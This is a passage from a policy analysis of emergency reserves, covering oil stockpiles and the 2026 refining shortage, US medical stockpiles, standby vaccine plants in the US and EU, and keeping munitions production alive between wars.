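The larger problem was the kind of oil in storage. Mitrova and colleagues report that crude made up 72% of the 400 million barrels, mostly from the United States and Japan. Refined products made up only 28%, mostly from the European Union, which has the one-third rule. By late August crude was no longer the main shortage. Brent, the world benchmark, cost around $90 a barrel, down from more than $125 at its April peak, while gasoline, diesel and jet fuel traded at $150 to $190.

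The crack spread is the gap between the price of a fuel and the price of crude, and it rises when refining capacity is scarce. In mid-August the US crack spread for diesel passed $100 a barrel, more than the crude itself, which cost about $85.

A refinery heats crude to separate it into lighter and heavier parts, and further units, such as hydrocrackers, turn the heavy parts into diesel and jet fuel. A country's output of fuel is therefore limited by whichever is scarcer:

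*fuel output = the smaller of crude supply and refining capacity.*

A region that can refine 10 units of crude a day but receives only 7 can raise its output to 10 by drawing 3 units a day from a reserve. If attacks on its refineries cut their capacity to 6, the region already receives more crude than it can process, so drawing from the reserve would not raise its output.

The world went through both situations in 2026. In April and May refineries in the Middle East and Asia processed over 7.5 million barrels a day less than before the war, and many in Asia were short of crude. Mitrova and colleagues list the reserve releases among the reasons these refineries could later process more. By August, however, the tightest limit was refining itself, for several reasons at once:

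- Refineries in the Gulf were damaged or cut off. They had exported more than 5 million barrels of products a day before the war. Some tankers were carrying crude through the strait with their tracking signals off, but shipments of refined fuel had barely recovered.
- Ukraine had struck Russian refineries at least 100 times in about a year. Russia's exports of diesel and similar fuels fell from more than 800,000 barrels a day in 2025 to about 50,000 by the end of July.
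- US refineries were running at 97.2% of capacity, so they had almost nothing left to add.
- China had plenty of idle refineries, but its government limits fuel exports through quotas.

In July, these problems together cut the world's seaborne trade in refined products by 3.8 million barrels a day compared with a year earlier. More than half of the drop was in diesel and jet fuel.

This sort of loss is hard to cover with a stock because repairs can take so long. At a panel in August, the energy analyst Kevin Book said that crews can fix a pipeline in days or weeks, while a refinery can take months or years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the transcript as *The Iran War at Six Months* (2026). By the bridging rule, a country needs a many times larger stock of finished fuel to cover the loss of a refinery than of crude to cover a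 broken pipeline. In practice, countries had stored more crude than finished fuel, even though crude was quicker to replace.

The reasons for that choice were that finished fuels cost more to store, deteriorate over time and come in many grades, and that a country cannot know in advance which one will run short. Even the products that the Europeans released were scattered among different places and grades. Mitrova and colleagues suggest storing more fuel where it makes sense and keeping a minimum of refining capacity: units that could restart, import terminals, and pipelines to the places that need the fuel. They do not want governments to save every old refinery. Wealthy countries have lost nearly 2 million barrels a day of refining capacity in the past decade, and the IEA expects another 1.6 million to close between 2025 and 2030.

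China's underused refineries show why it matters who owns spare capacity. State-owned plants were using 73% to 74% of their capacity and small independent ones about 50%. Many of their operators would have welcomed the chance to export more at these fuel prices, but they could do so only if they had crude and Beijing allowed the sale. A hospital with a diesel generator can rely on Chinese refineries or crude stored in Louisiana only if someone can refine the oil and is willing to sell the diesel.

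### Diesel in October

Governments shifted their focus to diesel in the autumn. Abnett and Hansen (2026) report in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* that the G7 countries agreed on October 2 to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel, after President Trump had warned that he might ban US diesel exports unless they put more diesel on the market. Abnett and Hansen also report that the IEA decided five days later to speed up the releases pledged in March and give priority to diesel.

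The IEA said that this could bring about 100 million barrels to market. Analysts and some governments doubted that much of it was new, and the figures support them. Members had released about 325 million of the original 400 million barrels by then, leaving 75 million. The extra 25 million or so can be explained by some countries having released more than they pledged, which meant that the others had more than 75 million left to release. Releasing pledged oil sooner is useful if it reaches the market when the shortage is worse, but it does not increase the total.

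Diesel was the main concern. IEA members still had more than 200 million barrels of it in public stocks, out of about 1.1 billion barrels of all kinds. IEA head Fatih Birol asked all members in a letter to consider releasing more diesel, including those that had already kept their promises, according to The Brussels Times' *International Energy Agency urges extra diesel release* (2026). By the end of the month, EU countries had pledged 20.5 million barrels, according to Euronews' *EU countries pledge 20.5mn diesel barrels as winter supply fears grow* (2026). In July, seaborne trade in diesel and jet fuel was down by at least 1.9 million barrels a day. At that rate, the EU's pledge would replace the lost supply for at most 11 days, and all 200 million barrels would replace it for about 105.

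The shortage also led some countries to keep more fuel for themselves. Russia banned diesel exports in July to supply its own drivers, China had restricted its exports in the spring, and South Korea said it would limit exports of refined products to the previous year's level. Japan reserved its strategic barrels for its own refineries. Book argued at the CSIS panel that such measures made shortages worse, because oil could no longer go where buyers needed it most. Importers planning for a general shortage should therefore expect some of their suppliers to stop selling to them.

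### Why crude stayed cheaper than forecast

Brent crude peaked at a little over $125 a barrel, although some physical cargoes in the worst-hit regions sold for $130 to $140. In March the oil analyst Rory Johnston had expected crude to reach $150 or even $200. He explained on ChinaTalk that supply had fallen so far that prices would have to rise enough to cut world demand by 5 to 7 million barrels a day. The last comparable drop in demand came during the lockdowns of 2020.

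US officials credit their own policies, and Vice President J.D. Vance has praised the energy and treasury secretaries for absorbing much of the shock. The reserves certainly helped, since they gave refineries crude that they would otherwise have had to bid for. But Johnston's forecast already included the releases and the Saudi pipeline to the Red Sea, so neither can explain much of his error. The US release was faster than many analysts expected, but it peaked at 1.4 million barrels a day, far less than the 5 to 7 million that Johnston thought was missing after counting the reserves.

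He had not foreseen that China would cut its crude imports by about 5 million barrels a day, or 45%. By the end of June it had imported roughly 450 million barrels less than it would have at its winter pace. That is more than the IEA's members had pledged and over 50% more than they had delivered by July. The import figures are fairly reliable because Johnston checks China's customs data against tanker movements.

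Analysts are less sure how China managed it. Roger Diwan, an analyst at S&P, told the CSIS panel that China had been importing about 2 million barrels a day more than it needed, so it could stop those extra imports at once and take the other 3 million from storage. Johnston was more puzzled, because satellite images showed that China's visible crude tanks had until recently been fuller than on March 1, and traffic in Chinese cities had hardly changed. China's refineries had cut their use of crude by about 3 million barrels a day, which still left 2 million unexplained. He suspected that Beijing had drawn on underground crude and on large hidden stocks of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel. Electric vehicles had also replaced some oil. China does not publish its oil inventories, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

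Rerouting and secret shipments mattered more as the months went on. By August tankers were carrying an estimated 40% to 50% of the prewar volume of crude through Hormuz. US officials claimed considerably more, but the CSIS panelists doubted that commercial trackers could be missing that much oil. The Saudi pipeline became less useful for bypassing the strait after the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea.

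Part of the weak demand that held down the price of crude was a symptom of the fuel shortage. Refineries buy crude and drivers buy fuel, so when bombing shuts a refinery, the world needs less crude but also has less diesel. China's actions had a similar effect, because its refiners bought less crude, which lowered the price, and exported less fuel, which made diesel scarcer. The price of Brent therefore did not reflect the worst part of the crisis, which was the shortage of fuel.

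The world had also entered the war with unusually full inventories after a year of oversupply. Clayton Seigle, another CSIS panelist, argued that traders were afraid to bet on higher prices because President Trump kept predicting a quick end to the war.

China's import cut best explains the failed forecasts, because it was large enough to account for them and few people expected it. The reserves did much of what their owners had planned, but they would not have prevented a far higher price on their own. Other countries in effect had a buffer that belonged to a government with no duty to use it for them. Johnston and the others on ChinaTalk disagreed about Beijing's motives, which might have been to protect its trading partners, to keep its own economy running or to win a concession from Washington. Importers cannot count on any of these motives in the next crisis.

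### An almost empty reserve

By late October, companies had agreed to borrow the last of the American share, about 40 million barrels, according to Reuters' *Oil stocks in U.S. strategic petroleum reserve fall to lowest level* (2026). As deliveries continued, the reserve fell to 270.5 million barrels on November 27, according to EconoTimes' *US commercial crude stocks rise 3.3 million barrels in week* (2026). It had last been that low in August 1982, when the government was still filling it. US companies held another 422.2 million barrels of crude, only slightly less than a year earlier.

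The reserve had lost about 144.5 million barrels since the start of the war, so companies may still be due about 27 million of the 172 million. If they collect all of that before returning any oil, the reserve will fall to about 243 million barrels. The law bars the government from making certain limited drawdowns when the stock is below 252.4 million. The exchanges are made under a different legal authority and might continue, but the president would have fewer options in another emergency.

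The borrowers have to return their oil between November 2026 and 2028. With an average premium of 24%, they would owe about 213 million barrels, which would bring the reserve to roughly 456 million, above its prewar level. The main attraction of an exchange is that the borrowers refill the reserve. After the emergency sale of 2022, the government had to find money to buy oil back, and Congress took away $10.4 billion of the revenue while canceling other planned sales. The reserve held about 580 million barrels before that sale and 413 million at the end of 2025.

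Refilling will still be slow. By design, the reserve can release oil about six times faster than it can be refilled, which implies a filling rate of about 730,000 barrels a day. At 56% of that rate, adding 213 million barrels would take more than 500 days. If oil is still scarce when the loans come due, borrowers will also have to buy it to repay them, which will drive up the price for everyone else.

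Exchange premiums are paid in oil, so they do not fund repairs. GAO reported a maintenance backlog of about $230 million, which does not cover everything the reserve needs. Employ America's *Trade the SPR, Save the SPR* proposed selling up to 39 million barrels for cash instead of lending them. The government would sign contracts to buy the same amount later at a fixed price and, if Congress agreed, spend the money left over on repairs. This works only if oil for later delivery is cheaper than oil today. The reserve would also end up with fewer barrels than after an exchange, though extra barrels are of little use if the wells cannot bring them up.

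Until the oil comes back, the United States has less protection against a second disruption. Its rivals can see this because the government publishes the reserve's level every week.

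## Medical stockpiles and standby vaccine plants

Crude oil can sit in a salt cavern for decades, but most medicines expire a few years after they leave the factory. Anyone who stores them has to keep buying them even if no emergency ever comes. If the owner renews the stock evenly,

*yearly replacement cost = value of the stock ÷ shelf life in years.*

A hospital group that holds $10 million of antibiotics with a five-year shelf life spends $2 million a year replacing expired stock. Rotation, which means using or selling goods before they expire and replacing them with fresh ones, avoids most of this cost. It works for gloves and common antibiotics, which hospitals use every day, but not for smallpox vaccine, which hardly anyone buys in a normal year.

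The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the US Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines and medical supplies. The stockpile held $11.9 billion of goods in fiscal year 2025, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). Congress gave it $1 billion for 2026, with about $940 million for the program itself and the rest for salaries. If all the program money went to replacing goods, it would renew the stock about once every 13 years. Ventilators may last that long, and testing can extend the life of some drugs, but the money also has to pay for warehouses and new products.

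ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) puts the stockpile's needs for 2027 at $2.05 billion, about twice what the president requested. Spending at that rate would renew the stock roughly every six years. The estimate deliberately leaves out competing priorities and comes from the agency that would spend the money, but the products' shelf lives also suggest that the stockpile needs more than the president requested. Costs are also growing because ASPR plans to move up to 11 more products into the stockpile by 2029.

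### What the stockpile holds and how it ships

The health secretary decides what to store and must review the contents every year against current threats, with advice from a group of federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023), the group failed to carry out the reviews for fiscal years 2017 to 2019. Those reviews would have guided purchases for 2020 to 2022, so officials relied on older reviews and their own judgment in the pandemic years.

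From 2015 to 2021, about three-quarters of the money for supplies unrelated to COVID-19 went to two threats, smallpox and anthrax. One argument for this is that few buyers other than governments want these products, so companies might stop making them without the stockpile, whereas masks and gloves have an ordinary market. But mask and glove producers build their factories for ordinary demand, and in a pandemic every hospital wants more at once.

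Most of the goods are in warehouses at undisclosed locations. Victims of nerve agents need treatment within minutes, so the stockpile also keeps antidotes at more than 1,340 local sites. A state that runs short can send a request to ASPR without an emergency declaration, and ASPR may fill all, part or none of it. The state then has to unload the goods, store them and get them to hospitals, so the drawdown rate depends on local staff and trucks as well as on the federal warehouses.

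The stockpile got supplies to New York City within seven hours on September 11, 2001, according to ASPR's *Stockpile Responses*. For years it kept "push packages," ready-packed containers that could reach any part of the country within 12 hours of a decision to send them. ASPR ended them in 2025, along with its kits for temporary medical shelters. It also closed three warehouses, two of which held protective equipment, and expected this to free about $48 million for other uses in 2026. The push packages made up less than 5% of the stockpile and arrived whole, even if the recipient didn't need everything in them. Their loss matters mainly in the first day or two of an emergency.

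The administration wants states to build their own stockpiles, but its 2027 budget request would eliminate the Hospital Preparedness Program, one of the grants that states can use to prepare to receive federal supplies.

### Keeping drugs past their expiry date

A drug's expiration date marks how long the manufacturer has shown the drug to be stable, but many drugs last longer. Since 1986, the US government has used the Shelf-Life Extension Program to avoid replacing entire stockpiles every few years, according to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Expiration Dating Extension*. The Defense Department runs the program, and the FDA tests the drugs for a fee.

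The stockpile's staff track the expiry date of each eligible lot (a single manufacturing batch). As the date approaches, they can send samples to the FDA if an extension would save enough money, and FDA chemists test whether the drug is still stable. According to ASPR's *Inventory Overview*, passing the first test typically adds 12 to 24 months, and later tests can add more. If a lot fails, the stockpile removes and replaces it. An extension covers only the tested lot, and only under the same storage conditions, because heat or damp can ruin a drug early.

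ProPharma Group (2012), a consultancy, reported that 88% of 3,005 lots from 122 drug products qualified for an extension of their expiry dates. The government tests each lot rather than ignoring the dates because some lots do not qualify. These were well-kept federal stocks, so the result may not hold for drugs kept in a hot storeroom.

Extending a five-year shelf life to seven years cuts the yearly replacement cost by 29%. The hospital group with $10 million of antibiotics would spend about $1.4 million a year instead of $2 million, before testing fees. But the group could not join the program, which accepted only federal stockpiles as of September 2023. A state that takes over part of the federal role would have to throw away drugs that the federal government could have kept, so the same stock would cost the country more.

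In 2012 the stockpile stopped relabeling goods whose shelf life had been extended, partly because relabeling was expensive and the goods could not ship while it was being done. Hospitals learn the new date from a letter or from ASPR's website, so a nurse who opens a box in an emergency may see an expiry date that has already passed.

### Stock that stays with the manufacturer

The government can also pay a manufacturer or distributor to hold an agreed amount of a product, which is called vendor-managed inventory. The vendor sells its oldest units to ordinary customers and replaces them with new ones, so the government does not pay for expired goods. Delivery takes 24 to 36 hours. Switzerland and Finland require drug companies by law to hold stocks, while the US government buys the service by contract.

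The vendor's ordinary sales limit the size of such a reserve. If the vendor sells *C* units a year, the product lasts *L* years and customers insist on at least *r* years of remaining life, then

*largest reserve the vendor can rotate = C(L − r).*

Suppose a vendor sells 2 million courses of an antibiotic a year. The drug lasts five years, and pharmacies want at least two years left on it, so the vendor can rotate three years of sales, or 6 million courses. If the government wants 20 million, the other 14 million will become too old to sell.

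HHS ran into this limit with some oral antibiotics, which the stockpile needed in larger amounts than the market could absorb. In 2017, HHS ended all of its vendor contracts because it judged that they were not cost-effective or did not meet other goals. It resumed signing them during the pandemic, and by 2022 they made up about 10% of the stockpile's contracts.

Vendor-managed stock is a weak defense against a vendor withholding goods. The U.S. Code's *Strategic National Stockpile and security countermeasure procurements* defines the stockpile to include vendor agreements as well as physical goods, so a promise to deliver can legally count as part of the reserve, as a ticket does for oil. If the vendor withholds deliveries, the government could lose its regular supply and its reserve at the same time. Goods in a government warehouse cost more to keep fresh, but the government can ship them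 without the vendor's consent.

### The masks that ran out

The stockpile used money that Congress provided in 2006 to buy 104 million N95 respirators, which filter fine particles from the air, and 52 million simpler surgical masks. These figures come from doc.surf's *Strategic National Stockpile*, a copy of a wiki article. The stockpile issued about 85 million N95s during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. HHS then repeatedly chose to buy other supplies instead of replacing them, according to the Congressional Research Service. In early 2020 officials counted about 12 million N95s and 30 million surgical masks. They estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95s in a year.

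| N95 respirators | Number | Days of cover in a severe pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Bought with the 2006 money | 104 million | 11 |
| Issued in 2009 | 85 million | 9 |
| In stock in early 2020 | 12 million | 1 |

A full stock would therefore have covered the whole country for about ten more days. That would have been valuable in early 2020 because the virus did not hit every region at once. If only a tenth of the country had needed the extra 92 million respirators, they would have lasted more than three months. But the Congressional Research Service is right that demand would probably have exceeded even a full stock, since the government never designed it for a long national emergency. By the bridging rule, ten days is far too little when producers need months to expand.

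The HHS inspector general's audit *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023) recommended that ASPR take account of foreign supply chains and just-in-time inventories when it decides what to buy each year. A hospital that keeps three days' worth of masks and buys them from overseas will need the stockpile within the first week of a disruption.

ASPR has also paid for new factories, including $908 million for protective equipment in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. For medical gloves, a factory alone would have left the country dependent on foreign rubber. ASPR's current contracts provide $81.3 million for making the gloves, $144.8 million for making the rubber and $136 million for the chemicals used in the rubber.

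### A reserve of drug ingredients

An active pharmaceutical ingredient is the substance that gives a medicine its effect. In August 2025 President Trump ordered ASPR to fill a reserve of these ingredients that his first administration had created. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures American Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Resilience* (2025) described a list of about 26 critical drugs. ASPR had 30 days to choose the drugs and 120 days to prepare the storage site, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Trump's API executive order could affect health systems*. Over the following year HHS was to extend the list to 86 drugs and propose a second site.

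The order's main argument, quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Amid tariff-fueled onshoring push, Trump signs order to boost US stockpiling*, is that ingredients usually cost less and last longer than finished drugs. Governments chose to store crude oil instead of diesel for similar reasons, with a similar drawback. A factory must turn antibiotic powder into tablets or sterile vials before patients can use it. ASPR's plans for the reserve include this conversion as well as storage and retesting.

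Hurricane Helene caused a shortage at the finishing stage in 2024 by closing a North Carolina plant where Baxter made intravenous fluids. These fluids are mostly water and salt, so a reserve of ingredients would not have helped. Federal agencies worked with Baxter and others to bring in about 13.9 million units on 98 flights from at least five plants abroad. The FDA relaxed its enforcement of import rules, and most customs clearances took less than a day instead of the usual 60 days or more. Officials can therefore replace a medicine faster by changing how they apply the rules. But the foreign plants had to be willing to sell, and planners cannot assume that when supplies are being withheld.

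ASPR now includes planning for such events in its manufacturing contracts. ASPR (2026) warns that the same flood or power outage may hit extra production lines at one site, and that a workable backup plan needs trained staff, reliable inputs and quality systems.

The first ingredients went into the reserve in late December 2025, and ASPR expected to have all the required quantities for the most critical drugs by spring 2026. In September, ASPR's *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026) reported only "initial supplies" of ingredients for six classes of drugs, including antibiotics, painkillers and hormones. The ASPR program in charge of the reserve received $10 million for 2026, and the administration requested $327 million for 2027.

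Drug companies have donated some of the ingredients. BioSpace's *Big Pharma Tight-Lipped on Details of API Stockpile Deals* reports that GSK promised 98.8 kilograms of albuterol, which asthma patients inhale to open their airways, and that Bristol Myers Squibb promised 6.5 tons of apixaban, a blood thinner. A typical inhaler holds about 20 milligrams, so GSK's donation is enough for nearly 5 million inhalers. Americans fill tens of millions of albuterol prescriptions a year, so those inhalers would probably last weeks. At the usual dose of 10 milligrams a day, the apixaban would treat at least 1.6 million patients for a year.

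ASPR was still evaluating ingredients for blood thinners in September 2026, which suggests that the promised apixaban had not arrived. But ASPR may have counted it separately, because the company had offered finished tablets rather than ingredients.

Companies later agreed to contribute another 290 metric tons of ingredients, according to IANS's *US builds emergency medicine stockpile* (2026). Days of cover for each drug would be a far more useful figure than weight, which is a poor guide to how long the reserve would last. For example, a ten-day course of the antibiotic amoxicillin can take 15 grams, so 98.8 kilograms would treat only about 6,600 patients.

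### Three American plants on standby

The government cannot store a vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet, so it can only keep a plant ready to make one. In 2009 the United States produced effective H1N1 vaccines, but they were not widely available until the virus had spread. HHS responded in 2012 by creating three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. HHS (2012) put the contracts at about $163 million over eight years for Emergent's center in Baltimore, $60 million over four years for Novartis in North Carolina, and $176 million over five years for Texas A&M University.

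Each center had to be able to supply at least 50 million finished doses within four months of the start of a flu pandemic. Between emergencies, the centers were supposed to stay in practice by training workers and making products for other companies.

GAO's *HHS Should Plan for Medical Countermeasure Development and Manufacturing Risks* (2023) explains how this plan failed. The government spent about $400 million on construction, equipment and training, and the centers' operators added about $205 million. But before COVID-19, HHS placed only six production orders, worth $33 million in total, or about $4 million a year across the whole program. Officials estimated that keeping just one plant ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. In 2018 an internal review found that two of the centers were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%.

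Other companies were reluctant to fill the gap because they feared that the government would displace their products in an emergency, and because the centers had no record of making approved products. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS office in charge, sought money from Congress to sustain the plants, but HHS's budgets for 2018 to 2020 did not include it. BARDA also avoided officially designating the centers as ready for work on other companies' products, because it would then have had to pay the centers fees it could not afford.

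GAO distinguishes between capacity (buildings and equipment) and capability (skilled workers, materials and quality control). HHS had paid for capacity but had not spent enough to maintain capability. It had intended the plants to be on warm standby, but without enough experienced staff or regular production, they were closer to cold standby.

### Contamination in Baltimore

Only two centers were still in the program when the COVID-19 pandemic began. CSL Seqirus, which had taken over the Novartis plant, had left in 2018 without receiving any production orders. HHS spent more than $750 million to reserve capacity at the Baltimore and Texas plants, over 20 times the value of all its earlier orders. The money paid for equipment and new staff, and BARDA held daily calls with both plants. But the plants had to create quality systems that a plant in regular production would already have tested.

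In Baltimore, Emergent was making ingredients for the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. Material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and Emergent had to discard up to 15 million doses' worth of the latter in early 2021. The plant stopped production from April to July, and an FDA inspection found breaches of manufacturing rules that could have led to the contamination. Congressional investigators later estimated that Emergent's failures led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine in total. HHS and Emergent agreed to end the contract in November 2021.

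The Texas center had problems too. BARDA's auditors found inconsistent records at its main subcontractor and departures from the procedure for assessing manufacturing risks. None of the centers met the goal of reliably making vaccine for the whole country.

BARDA's officials blamed these problems on the years without regular work. That explanation suits BARDA because it puts the blame on a missing budget rather than on its own supervision. Idleness cannot be the only cause of the contamination, because the Texas plant had been idle too, and the Baltimore plant had the added risk of handling two vaccines. Still, idleness would plausibly make such mistakes more likely and harder to catch.

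A vaccine plant has to prove that it can make a product to the same standard many times in a row. Through regular production, workers learn to notice when something is wrong, and managers find out which equipment and suppliers are unreliable. According to BARDA, the centers gained little of this experience from making small batches for clinical trials, because commercial-scale production is a different task. Ammunition lines need peacetime orders for similar reasons. Regular production also makes it easier for the government to check a plant. BARDA officials told GAO that they had difficulty assessing a center that was not making anything.

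### Reserved capacity in Europe

The European Union pays for priority at plants that are already operating. Its program, EU FAB, had a budget of €160 million a year when HaDEA (2022), the EU's health and digital agency, invited companies to bid. In June 2023 four contractors, including Pfizer, agreed to reserve capacity for a total of 325 million doses a year (HaDEA, 2023). The network covers three types of vaccine, including mRNA, and has producers in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain.

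Between emergencies, the plants make their usual products. In return for the fee, the companies stay ready to start production when the EU sends a manufacturing notice, and they give the EU's orders priority. They must also keep their facilities up to date and monitor their supply chains, "including stockpiling where necessary," according to Zawya's *EU secures vaccine deals with Pfizer and others for future pandemic*.

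The budget works out to about €0.49 a year for each dose of annual capacity and averages €40 million per contractor, close to what US officials thought a single ready plant would cost. The promised 325 million doses a year would be useful, but the EU has about 450 million people, so making one dose for everyone would take nearly 17 months and two doses almost three years. EU FAB can therefore only supplement the vaccine that companies make elsewhere.

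Before production starts, the EU has to recognize an emergency, choose the vaccines, sign contracts to buy them and decide to activate the plants, according to an outline from the European Commission (2022). HaDEA nevertheless promised that the EU could activate this capacity "quickly." If another company owns the vaccine, the plant's staff also have to learn how to make it. In the American program, an order to transfer production of an anthrax vaccine ingredient to the Texas center ran from 2016 to 2017. A government that measures activation time only from its decision to start the plants will underestimate how long people must wait for a vaccine.

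EU FAB avoids the main weakness of the American centers because its plants have trained workers and regular customers. It may also better address outside customers' fear of losing their place in the plant, because it pays the plant's owner for accepting the interruption. Customers in the American program faced that risk without compensation.

The drawback is that the plant already uses the reserved capacity for other products, so it has to make less of them when the EU needs that capacity. If one of them is a childhood vaccine, the government needs a stock of it large enough to last until normal production resumes.

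A plant that collects a standby fee may still be unable to switch products on time. The most convincing test would be to order a commercial-size batch at short notice and count the days until it passes quality control. The government would have to pay for the batch and the lost production, but it would learn before an emergency if the plant could not deliver on time.

### Flu vaccine and the value of routine production

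The United States has a similar arrangement for pandemic flu. ASPR holds contracts with companies that make licensed seasonal flu vaccines. These companies regularly update their vaccines for new strains, so seasonal production is close to a full rehearsal for a pandemic. The program also makes vaccine against strains that might cause a pandemic, and in fiscal year 2025 it met its target of two bulk lots.

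ASPR reports that American plants could make 660 million doses of antigen, the part of a vaccine that trains the immune system, within six months of receiving a suitable virus. This is an estimate, since no pandemic tested it in 2025, but it is based on factories that run every year, whereas the 2012 centers had no comparable operating record.

Even a plant already in production needs a reliable supply of inputs. Manufacturers grow some flu vaccines in chicken eggs, so ASPR pays for a supply of eggs for use in a pandemic. H5N1 bird flu has spread through commercial poultry and could threaten that supply just when the country needs it for a vaccine. ASPR also supports vaccines that do not need eggs, including a type grown in cells.

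HHS has tried to apply the same principle more widely. It replaced the 2012 centers with a consortium called BioMaP, and BARDA hoped that large manufacturers would join and keep their workers trained through their commercial business. The aim in 2022 was to make enough vaccine for the US population within 130 days of identifying a threat. But GAO found in early 2023 that BioMaP had no dedicated funding, and officials from one of the old centers warned that without regular orders the consortium would be an "on-paper" exercise. In July 2026 ASPR still listed maintaining domestic manufacturing among its main challenges.

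Some vaccines need an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, to work well against a new flu virus. ASPR stores adjuvants so that effective vaccines are available sooner. It had 162 million doses in fiscal year 2025, but its target for 2027 is 100 million, enough for about 15% of the antigen doses it expects the plants to make in their first six months.

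## Keeping munitions production alive between wars

The American vaccine centers had too little regular work to be reliable in an emergency. Missile and shell factories have the same problem, and decades may pass before a war in which they are needed.

Demand for the Patriot interceptor, a ground-launched missile that shoots down aircraft and other missiles, rises sharply in war. CSIS estimated that the US stock fell by some 65% in the five months after the war with Iran began, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that between 759 and 827 remained, so the United States must have started with roughly 2,300 and used about 1,500. If a missile lasts 20 years, replacing expired ones in a stock of that size takes only about 115 a year, roughly one-thirtieth of the rate at which the United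 States used them in the war.

No company would build a factory sized for wartime production if it expected only peacetime orders. After the Cold War the US government expected only short regional wars, and in 1993 it told defense companies to merge or find other business. The number of prime contractors in aerospace and defense fell from 51 to 5, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. The remaining companies designed their plants to be efficient at peacetime rates because nobody was paying for spare capacity.

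Munitions also do badly in budget negotiations. The armed services often cut missile orders to pay for something else, because a ship or aircraft is visible for 30 years, while a missile is stored in a bunker and may never be used. Orders therefore swing widely. The US Air Force's missile budget rose from $2.2 billion in 2021 to $6.0 billion in 2024 and fell to $3.7 billion in 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Plans Major Boost in Spending and Research on Mass-Producing Munitions*. The government plans to spend $16 billion in 2029.

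### The minimum sustaining rate

The minimum sustaining rate is the lowest output at which a production line and its suppliers can stay in operation. If output falls below that rate, workers leave, and suppliers stop making the parts or close. The Pentagon's budget documents list this rate for each missile, along with an economical rate (one eight-hour shift, five days a week) and a maximum rate (several shifts with existing tools). Moving from one shift to several is slow even if the building is ready, because the company has to hire workers and its suppliers have to expand.

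A large enough stock can keep a line alive by itself, since the owner has to replace missiles as they expire:

*smallest stock that sustains the line = minimum sustaining rate × shelf life in years.*

Suppose a production line needs orders for 100 missiles a year to stay open, and each missile lasts 20 years. An army that keeps a stock of 2,000 will replace 100 a year, which is just enough. If engineers extend the missiles' life to 30 years, the army needs only 67 new ones a year, and the line will close unless the army increases its stock to 3,000 or foreign customers buy the other 33. Longer shelf lives save money on both antibiotics and missiles, but they can also end production of a missile that has no other buyers.

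Governments have several other ways to preserve production:

- **Government-owned plants.** The state owns the plant and a contractor runs it, as at the US Army's shell plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania. The plant can survive years of small orders that would lead a private owner to sell the site, but the government has to pay to modernize it.
- **Stored tooling.** Special tools and test equipment take a long time to build, so a government can keep them after a line closes. This is cold standby, and it preserves neither the workers nor the suppliers.
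- **Early purchases of slow parts.** The government or manufacturer buys components with long delivery times before it needs them, or buys a lifetime supply of a chip that is going out of production.
- **Multi-year contracts.** A promise to buy for several years gives companies a reason to invest in machines and staff. In its 2026 budget, Congress allowed such contracts for eight types of missile.

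### The slowest supplier

Missile output depends on the scarcest part or production step, just as fuel output in 2026 depended on the scarcer of crude and refining capacity. Suppose a factory can assemble 20 missiles a month, but the only supplier of the seeker, the part that guides the missile to its target, can deliver 10. The factory can make only 10 missiles a month, and a second assembly hall would not raise output. With 120 seekers in storage, it could make 20 a month for a year, giving the supplier time to expand. A stock of the scarcest part can be a cheap substitute for a stock of finished missiles, as long as the part does not spoil and the design does not change.

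Finding the slowest part is difficult because it often comes from a supplier's supplier. According to Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, 98% of the critical components at these lower levels came from a single source in a 2010s study of 35 important munitions. If such a supplier has an accident, goes out of business or restricts its sales, every line that depends on it stops. The Pentagon had already concluded after an exercise in 1982 that a six-month effort to raise production would achieve almost nothing, partly because of single-source parts and long delivery times.

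### Shells without bodies

A 155 mm shell is simpler than a missile. One plant forges and machines the steel body, and another fills it with explosive and packs it. US plants made about 14,000 shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the Army aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. By March 2026, production had reached 36,000 a month, according to the Pentagon's inspector general (Breaking Defense, *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal*, 2026).

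The inspector general concluded that the steel bodies were what kept the Army from reaching 100,000.

| Plant | Goal for shell bodies per month | Output in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The plants were making about 10,000 more shell bodies a month than the Army was making finished rounds. A later step may also have been slowing production, or the newest bodies may not have reached the filling plants yet. But the filling plants could not have filled more than 46,000 shells a month for long, however fast they worked.

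The new Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million. To save time, the contractor, General Dynamics, adapted machines designed for the M107, a shell that dates from 1958, to make the newer M795. Army officials accepted the risk because the equipment was already available, but by March 2026 the plant had not made any shell bodies that met the contract's specifications. Stored tooling carries the same risk, since old machines save time only if they can make the parts the army uses now.

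Scranton fell 20,000 short because it had trouble upgrading its equipment. Government ownership had kept the plant open but did not make it easy to expand.

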